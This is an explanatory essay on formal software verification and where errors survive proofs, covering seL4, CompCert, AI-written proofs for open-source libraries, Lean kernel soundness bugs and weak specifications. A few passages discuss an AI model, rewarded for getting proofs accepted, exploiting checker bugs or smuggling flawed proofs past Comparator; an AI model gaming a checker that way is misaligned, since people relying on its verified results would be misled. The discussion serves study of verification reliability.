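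Java's library contained this line for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program and Joshua Bloch, who had written the code, publicised the bug in 2006. An array of 2³⁰ ordinary Java integers takes up four gigabytes, more memory than most computers had when Bloch wrote the code. The same line appears in a binary search that Jon Bentley proved correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley's reasoning was correct for the whole numbers of mathematics, which have no maximum, so it left out the obligation about 2³¹ − 1.

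The usual repair is

mid := low + (high − low) / 2

Since 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high*, the difference *high* − *low* is never larger than *high*, and the new *mid* lies between *low* and *high*. No step produces a number larger than one the program already holds, so the repaired program works for every array that Java allows.

Whether the original code is correct depends on the precondition. The code is correct, and will stay correct, if the precondition is "sorted, with at most 2³⁰ elements", but it is wrong if the precondition is only "sorted". Java's documentation required only a sorted array, so by the test of whether the limit was stated beforehand, this was a bug rather than a bounded domain.

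### Why there is no universal verifier

Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input. This result, that the halting problem has no solution, is one of two famous theorems sometimes taken to show that proving programs correct is hopeless. To see why it holds, suppose that somebody had written a program, H, that solved the problem. They could then write another, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. D loops for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong.

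In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Sorting lists correctly is one such property. Given any program P and any input for it, one can write a program Q that first runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts the list Q was given. Q sorts correctly exactly when P stops on that input. A method that always determined whether a program sorts correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

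Both theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle one could run it to see which happens. This method is of little use in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

The theorems rule out a single method that answers correctly for every program, including trick programs like D. We can still prove that binary search stops, because *high* − *low* shrinks on every pass. Practical verifiers don't try to handle every program. Some answer "don't know" when they can't find a proof, some accept only programs in a restricted language, and some need a person or a language model to supply the missing invariant. For any given set of axioms, there will always be programs that run for ever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Programmers seldom set out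 to write such programs, though. Someone who writes a useful program normally has a reason to think it works, and a proof states that reason in full.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small version of a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. The kernel has complete control of the machine, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program. seL4 consists of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies the processor's instructions directly. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that connects an abstract specification of the kernel to the C code.

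The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. This implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, and it is a far stronger property than the absence of crashes alone. But it is only as strong as the specification. The original specification let the scheduler pick any task that was ready to run, so the proof did not show that every task would get a turn.

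Klein and colleagues state that they assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. It was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or roughly 3,500 printed pages.

Researchers later removed the compiler from this list for some processors. They used a mathematical model of the processor to work out what the compiled kernel does, and automatic solvers to show that it matches the C code. If the compiler had introduced a mistake, the match would have failed. The check also covers cases where compiler writers and kernel programmers understood the rules of C differently. The disputes over signed overflow suggest that this is a real danger. The proof still assumed that the processor, the hand-written assembly and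 the start-up code worked correctly.

Trustworthy Systems compares such a proof to a contract. The system can still go wrong if the customer asked for the wrong thing or failed to mention something important, but the customer can at least rule out a mistake by the developers. The last claim goes a little too far, since the developers also wrote the start-up code and the assembly, which the proof did not cover. The comparison seems fair for the 7,500 lines that the proof did cover.

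Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved a theorem about a compiler, CompCert, rather than checking one compiled program, so their result covers every program that CompCert compiles. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the most notable achievements of computer-checked proof because it is a realistic C compiler that also optimises, rewriting programs to run faster.

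People often summarise the theorem as "the compiler preserves meaning". More exactly, let S be a C program and T the assembly code that CompCert produces from it. If S has no undefined behaviour, then

behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

A behaviour here is everything an outside observer could record, namely the sequence of inputs and outputs and whether the program stops or runs for ever. C sometimes allows a program several behaviours, for example by not specifying which of two function calls happens first. The compiler may choose among these behaviours but may not add a new one.

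The theorem has several gaps. It doesn't apply if CompCert doesn't compile the program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It doesn't limit how long T takes. It also doesn't show that the source program is correct, so a verified compiler will faithfully translate a buggy one. And it gives no guarantee about a program with undefined behaviour. CompCert defines signed integer overflow as wrapping round, but if the C version of the old binary search then reads position −1,073,741,824 of an array, that read is undefined and the theorem no longer applies.

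Evidence suggests that CompCert's proof made a practical difference. A study quoted on seL4's website used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs and look for compilers that translated them wrongly. In early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested for which Csmith could not find such an error, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its "middle end", where most optimisation takes place.

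A theorem about a program can also be combined with a theorem about a compiler. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) proved that 22 functions from a widely used compression library are safe in Clight, a simplified form of C that the CompCert compiler uses as an intermediate language. Each theorem holds only under the preconditions written for that function, and some also rely on assumptions about outside code. The researchers found that one of the decoders has undefined behaviour when it receives no input.

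### From 123 libraries to 239 theorems

Both seL4 and CompCert were designed with a proof in mind. Until recently, hardly anyone tried to verify ordinary open-source code written by other people, because the work was too slow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem to verify such code.

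Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a small test program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. Each test program is an entry point that passes its input to some part of the library. Claude turned tests from this project into formal specifications and then proved that the compiled programs satisfied them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

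The property is the same for all of them. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code) or a memory-safety error, such as reading beyond the end of an array. A proof establishes this for every such input, which fuzzing can never do. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so even a very long fuzzing campaign tries practically none of them.

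The theorem is about compiled code, as in the later work on seL4, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The code runs inside a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple open design, and of the parts of Linux that the program uses. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq. It also gives a figure of some 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, but 239 binaries of that size would need about 143 million, much closer to OpenNET's total.

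Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing these libraries. A failed proof can help find such bugs because an obligation that nobody can prove may be false, and a false one often leads to an input that breaks the program. Where Claude had to repair a library before the proof would go through, the theorem applies to the repaired version, and anyone running the old version still has the bug.

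These theorems guarantee much less than the one about seL4. A decompression library could return gibberish, exit normally and still satisfy the specification, unless the test program contained an assertion about the output. The theorem also covers only what the test program calls, so a function that no test reaches may still crash. There are 239 entry points in 123 libraries, or about two per library.

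In two other cases the team went further and proved that the output was right. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, follows the published description of the format. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that the interpreter agrees with a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. No proof could show that this account was accurate, so the team ran both interpreters on 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. Because the proof covers only agreement with the formal account, the 99.95% measures how well that account matches CPython.

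Microsoft makes the same distinction between safety and correct output in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the programming language Rust rules out broad classes of memory-safety bugs, while proofs in Lean show that the code computes what the cryptographic standards require. Cryptography suits this kind of work well because standards bodies have already specified in detail what the code should compute.

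The model of the machine also limits what the 239 theorems cover. OpenNET's list of omissions includes multithreaded programs, dynamic linking (in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts) and faulty hardware. Anthropic and Theorem themselves pointed out that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, a more elaborate version of the standard C library than the one in the proofs. For those users, the theorems are strong evidence but not proof. An overflow in the C source would probably show up on any processor, so proving that there is none on one processor is reassuring about the others. But a different compiler and a different C library produce different instructions, and nobody has proved anything about those.

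A team at the security firms Zellic and V12 has begun to close that gap. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a Lean proof that follows a program on an x86 processor with glibc from start to finish, and believes it is the first published proof of its kind. This is much harder than working with the RISC-V code. For example, the standard routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V code and 316 in the version that glibc picks for the team's processor.

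Leip is unusually explicit about its conditions. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, the kernel must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, and requires the run to end as specified only once the programmer's own code begins. The result is less weak than it may sound, because an engineer can check most of these conditions, which was impossible with the Patriot's "very long run times".

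### What proofs cost

By the usual estimate, verifying seL4's 7,500 lines of C took about 20 person-years, or about 375 lines per person per year. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, programming and a good deal of research on new tools. CompCert also took a lot of work, with proofs eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny. With so much work required, only a few critical programs were worth verifying.

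AI has greatly reduced the work of verifying programs, though by how much depends on the task. Lean (2026) gives the example of Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who verified a part of the language Move that stops programs from misusing references to data. The 39,000-line proof took him 27 working days with help from Claude, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies.

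Later projects needed less human help. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been expected to take years, used about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in). People only occasionally told the model what to do next. The x86 project began in mid-September 2026, and its theorem was published about six weeks later.

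The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of its value, since a long-winded proof establishes no more than a short one of the same theorem. Some code is also still laborious to verify. Shlyakhtun and colleagues record 1,595 agent sessions for a single decoding function in the compression library. But verification is no longer far too expensive for ordinary software.

As proofs become easier to produce, people spend more of their effort on specifications. Shlyakhtun and colleagues let AI agents write the proofs but kept control of the specifications and models themselves. This seems wise given an audit of CLEVER, a set of 161 formally specified programming problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong. A proof checker would still accept a valid proof that a program meets any of those 80.

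### Does a proof guarantee perfect reliability?

Anthropic argues in its announcement that the world needs ways to prove that code is free of bugs, and that formal verification "could provide this guarantee". A stronger claim is that verification can guarantee perfect reliability.

This is partly right. In the model, the chance that binary search gives a wrong answer on a sorted array of up to 2³⁰ elements is exactly zero, and so is the chance of a crash in the 239 test programs. Further testing could not raise either figure. Nothing can go wrong inside the model, which counts against the claim, nearly made by cousin_it, that no program is ever fully reliable.

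But reliability concerns a system in use, whereas a theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, the program meets its specification". It follows that

P(program violates its specification) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the processor corrupts a value during a run, and that every other assumption certainly holds. The proof then guarantees a failure probability of at most one in a million. Many corrupted values do no harm, so the true probability may be lower, but the proof cannot show that. A guarantee of perfect reliability would require a bound of zero, which no proof about seL4 or the RISC-V libraries provides. These proofs include hardware among their assumptions because they establish nothing about the individual chip.

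The inequality still shows why a proof is worth having. With a proof, the chance of failure depends on a list of assumptions that may fit on a page, rather than on how the program treats more inputs than anyone could ever try. Engineers can check or enforce such assumptions by testing a processor, measuring the length of an array or refusing any file over 64 megabytes.

Even a zero on the right would only mean that the program meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real and the method useful, but argue that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in saying that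 experts are still necessary, but the examples support their argument. Bentley's model had no largest integer, and the specification for the 239 test programs would accept gibberish.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and does not find the phrase very reassuring. For seL4, it means that the C code does only what a detailed specification permits, while for the libraries it means that certain test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes. A buyer cannot tell from the phrase alone which guarantee a system has.

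## Where do errors remain after a proof?

A proof depends on its assumptions, so bugs in verified software help show which assumptions are weak. Researchers have looked for such bugs by running random tests, reading code and, in 2026, using AI models. They found bugs in unverified code next to the verified code, in compilers and runtimes, in proof checkers, in models of hardware and in specifications.

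### Unverified code beside the proof

The tests of CompCert with Csmith offer a rare comparison between proved and unproved parts of the same program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool designed to write random C programs that have exactly one meaning under the C standard. To do this, it has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and 52 other cases in which the standard lets the compiler choose. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and with three or more compilers, the one in the minority was usually at fault.

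"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 new bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. CompCert also silently produced wrong code, but those bugs were in parts that its developers had not proved correct. Its proved optimisation passes lacked the bugs found in those of the other compilers. The proof is the most likely reason, since the same people ran the same test on all the compilers.

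A different problem in later versions of CompCert was that the compiler stopped with an internal error in some cases, which its theorem does not rule out. In a reply under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone familiar with CompCert's development recalled that 64-bit integers had been hard to add, and that Csmith found several such cases that had been forgotten.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with faulty networks and file systems, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

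| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could pass an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted it |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect only once if the network duplicates a packet |
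| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Verdi's server was written as if one call to the operating system would fetch a whole request. The network protocol does not guarantee this, so the server sometimes tried to interpret an incomplete request. Chapar's algorithm was proved correct for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. In both cases, the proved code had a precondition that the surrounding code did not ensure.

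Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are a small sample to generalise from. The study also excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it cannot show how common those are. Its stronger evidence is that Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines, so they are a good place to concentrate testing. Tools the researchers built for this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

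### The runtime and the compiler

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so the same file can contain a program and a proof about it. Ten AI agents used it to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but lean-zip's proofs cover the compression format too.

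*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author asked the AI model Claude to look for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

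Each entry in a ZIP archive begins with a header that includes the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

An even larger claimed size exposed the error in the runtime. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime needs another 24 bytes for its own records, so it asks for 24 + *n*. It did this sum in 64-bit unsigned arithmetic, which wraps round at 2⁶⁴. With *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number available, the result was

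(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Like the sum in Java's binary search, the code was correct for nearly every value. It needed the precondition *n* ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 25, which excludes only the 24 largest values. A fuzzer choosing *n* uniformly at random would hit one of these about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ tries, so 106 million runs would almost certainly have missed them. But fuzzers favour extreme values, and an attacker can write any size into a file.

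The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is a good result, but it is only partly due to the theorems, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program, proved or not. The fuzzing tested for crashes and memory errors and could have missed a file decompressed into the wrong data, so the evidence that lean-zip decompresses files correctly is the proof.

The compiled program can also differ from the one in the proof. In Lean, a basic function may have a logical definition that proofs use and separate native code that the processor runs. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the two disagreed for a function that extracts part of a text. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the native code returned the whole text.

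Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code. Trail of Bits used it to prove that a piece of extracted text was "a truly marvelous proof", and used ordinary evaluation to prove that the same text was empty. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The mismatch between compiled code and ordinary evaluation affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report, and fixed a related memory error within about three hours.

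The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, was not at fault. `native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled code gave the right answer, and Lean lists this axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that using the command means trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel. It recommends strict checks like those in Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs that doesn't allow the command. These checks protect mathematicians, but they don't fully protect someone running a verified program. A theorem about a program that extracts text would be about the logical definition, while the user's computer would run the native code, and no unusual axiom in the proof would reveal the difference.

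### The proof checker

A soundness bug is a mistake in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, which Lean calls `False`. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large collaboration that used Lean, called such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". People found unusually many in the summer of 2026, mostly with the help of AI.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had easier ways to cheat. On 25 July, three days after the release that fixed the bug, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and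 add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted Kumar's AI-assisted disproof and reported no suspicious axioms, even though the disproof was false.

The bug was in how Lean handles nested definitions of data types, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one before using it. If one of the definition's parameters played no part in the stored data, the translation dropped it before the kernel had checked it. Kumar's file put an invalid expression in such a parameter and derived a contradiction from it. Lean's normal input process would have rejected the expression, but the file sent the definition directly to the kernel.

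Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. He calls the bug a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. That distinction is important for mathematics, but less so for anyone relying on the checker's result. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1, and pointed out that the proofs behind any security or safety certificate based on Lean would need to be rechecked with a corrected kernel.

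Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers look for more bugs, and found several other mistakes in the kernel using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the resulting repairs and some precautionary changes. Two of the listed bugs, including the Collatz one, could also mislead users of Comparator. Selsam later used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes.

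One of these involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so it could accept A = B and B = C but reject A = C. The kernel also grouped expressions it had found equal, so it would accept A = C if it had already accepted the other two equations. A specially built file used this inconsistency to create a recursion rule whose type did not match its behaviour, and derived `False` from it.

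Another bug was in how Lean's kernel identified propositions. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must prevent users from extracting data from them. Otherwise, if one proof contained 0 and another contained 1, a user could extract both and conclude that 0 = 1. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the file, which disabled this safeguard.

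The last route was another overflow. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each piece of data, so that it can free the memory once no references remain. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a file could make this count overflow, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. The 18-gigabyte figure is consistent with a signed 32-bit count, which overflows at 2³¹ references, or about 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

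GMP, the arithmetic library that Lean used for very large numbers, had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. *Lean 4.33.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that Lean's official Linux releases had included an old version of GMP and that Lean now requires a newer one.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mentions several in Rocq, which Anthropic and Theorem used to check their proofs about open-source libraries. He traces a number of them to how Rocq's kernel handles recursive functions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants spiked in 2026 because AI models had become so good at finding them.

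### Does a second checker help?

Lean can export a proof so that a separate program can check it. The main alternative checker, nanoda, is an independent program written in Rust. Its record on the bugs of 2026 is good but not perfect.

| Bug in Lean's official checker | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | An older version accepted the disproof because of a different bug |
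| Other mistakes that Selsam had found by 1 August | It caught all of them |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | It caught both exploits |
| Unclear whether something was a proposition | It accepted the false proof |
| Overflow of the reference count | Unaffected, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

In the Collatz case, nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel had missed, but it failed to check a type name inside an expression. Kumar's file put such an expression in the parameter that Lean did not check, so both checkers accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel. Ariane 5's backup computer similarly failed because it ran the same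 faulty software as the main one.

If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply when someone is looking for a proof that both will accept. But an attacker still has to find a usable bug in each checker and exploit both bugs in a single proof, which is harder than exploiting one.

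Paulson was more sceptical. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the exploits in Selsam's first batch. Testers had made these exploits on purpose, so they don't show how often a second checker catches a false proof in ordinary use. Paulson mainly recommends keeping kernels small. Many of the faults arose in complicated features, such as nested data types, that some other proof assistants derive outside the kernel from a few simple rules.

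Lean's developers have also begun to verify the checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision, meaning that it cannot accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory has none. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check a new AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

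*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a logic only has to be consistent for us to trust its proofs that a program is safe. Suppose Lean proved that no input crashes a program, but some input does crash it in the mathematical model. Running the model on that input is a finite calculation, so Lean could also prove that the crash occurs, contradicting its first proof. This can't happen if the logic is consistent, so the safety claim must be true of the model.

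Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip test found the overflow. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A proof that passes both versions is unlikely to have passed because of a compiler bug, since two unrelated compilers would need to have the same bug. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so the case for trusting con-leche still rests partly on that kernel.

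These bugs are unlikely to affect an honest proof. According to the release notes, the three later ways of proving `False` need deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz file had to bypass Lean's normal input process. The danger is greater when an AI model writes the proof and its training rewards it for getting the checker to accept its proofs, but Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

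In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two Lean and security specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw will pass Comparator within a year and survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users. Max bets that one will. Thomas bets against it, despite believing that software "doesn't actually work: it just gets lucky sufficiently often". Thomas expects more bugs but thinks an exploit would look odd to experts, who can inspect a proof in many ways. The bet also covers a proof of a subtly wrong statement, an error that no checker is designed to detect.

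### Timing that the model leaves out

In January 2018, security researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way processors work ahead. A processor waiting for the result of a comparison predicts the result and starts on the instructions that would come next. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work.

Consider a line that checks an array index before using it:

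`if x < n then y := B[64 × A[x]]`

Here *A* has *n* elements. In the Spectre attack, the attacker first supplies many valid values of *x*, so that the processor will predict that the check succeeds. Then the attacker supplies an *x* beyond the end of *A*, where a secret byte, say 83, is stored. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 83, and fetches element 64 × 83 of *B* into its cache, a small, fast memory. When the check fails, the processor discards *y*, but the element of *B* stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 elements of *B* that the secret byte could have selected. Element 64 × 83 is the fastest to read, which reveals that the byte is 83.

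One could prove that this line never reads beyond the end of *A* in the usual mathematical model, where the processor carries out one instruction after another and caches and timing are left out. The processors also worked as described in their manuals, which specify the final contents of registers and memory but not how long a read will take.

In 2013 the seL4 kernel's developers proved that a suitably configured seL4 keeps one program's data from leaking to another, but their theorem explicitly excluded timing. Spectre therefore did not contradict it, and neither did Meltdown, which let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the kernel. The developers still had to add defences to the version for Intel-style processors, including one that hides most of the kernel's memory while other programs are running.

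The developers had stated the limit beforehand, but users could do little to stay within it. They can keep an array below 2³⁰ elements, but every operation a processor performs takes time. Until 2018, few users had reason to think that this gap in the proof would expose the contents of memory.

### Wrong and missing specifications

Even a perfect checker cannot check whether a theorem is the one somebody wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

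*ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, warns of another convention that is just as easy to overlook. Lean's functions return default values outside their usual domain. Dividing 17 by 0 gives 0 in Lean, with no error, whereas Hoare's division program would run for ever on the same numbers. So someone who proves a theorem about averages in Lean may have proved, without noticing, that the average of an empty list is 0.

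People often notice when a specification demands too much, because nobody can prove it. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, found three wrong statements that several rounds of AI review had missed. The AI agents kept failing to prove them and rewrote the proofs more and more drastically, until a person found counterexamples. The project recommends rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it repeatedly fail.

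A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumption is never true, and anything follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

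*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested a checking process by planting errors in formal models of games and in theorems about them. The process rejected all 12 invalid proofs. A separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their assumptions could never hold or because they covered no starting positions. But nothing detected the errors in the models' rules, or the theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model. To find those, someone has to compare the model with the actual game.

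Sometimes the specification states a different theorem from the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and the blog counted 290 of them as having Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

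### Do cheap proofs move the difficulty elsewhere?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the hard part is now writing specifications and models. They cite a test in which frontier AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions followed the rules of the language, but they matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. When asked to describe the database Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a description from the research paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its statements, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

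Keles adds that the old way of vetting specifications no longer works. Other researchers reviewed the specifications of seL4 and CompCert at length and built on them, and the work behind such a proof gave its authors a reputation to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can read.

Specifications vary greatly in size, though. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, but the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and considers the fact that the theorem could be proved to be the best evidence for them. This is reasonable evidence that the statement is not too strong, but it cannot rule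 out that the statement is too weak.

AI can also do some of the modelling when there is a working program to compare the model with. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. The team tested each translation against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second AI agent reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of the interpreter. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe how ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

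This method works well for finding out what a program does, but not what it should do, because an accurate copy of CPython includes CPython's bugs. Somebody had to decide, without a precise written definition of Python to consult, that those 418 behaviours were mistakes.

The difficulty has moved to the specification, but part of it was already there in 2017. The 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found that year in connecting code all arose because that code did not behave as the proofs assumed. If those assumptions count as part of the specification, 13 of the 16 bugs were specification problems, in systems whose developers had put years of expert work into the proofs.

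## Can a proof say anything about a physical machine?

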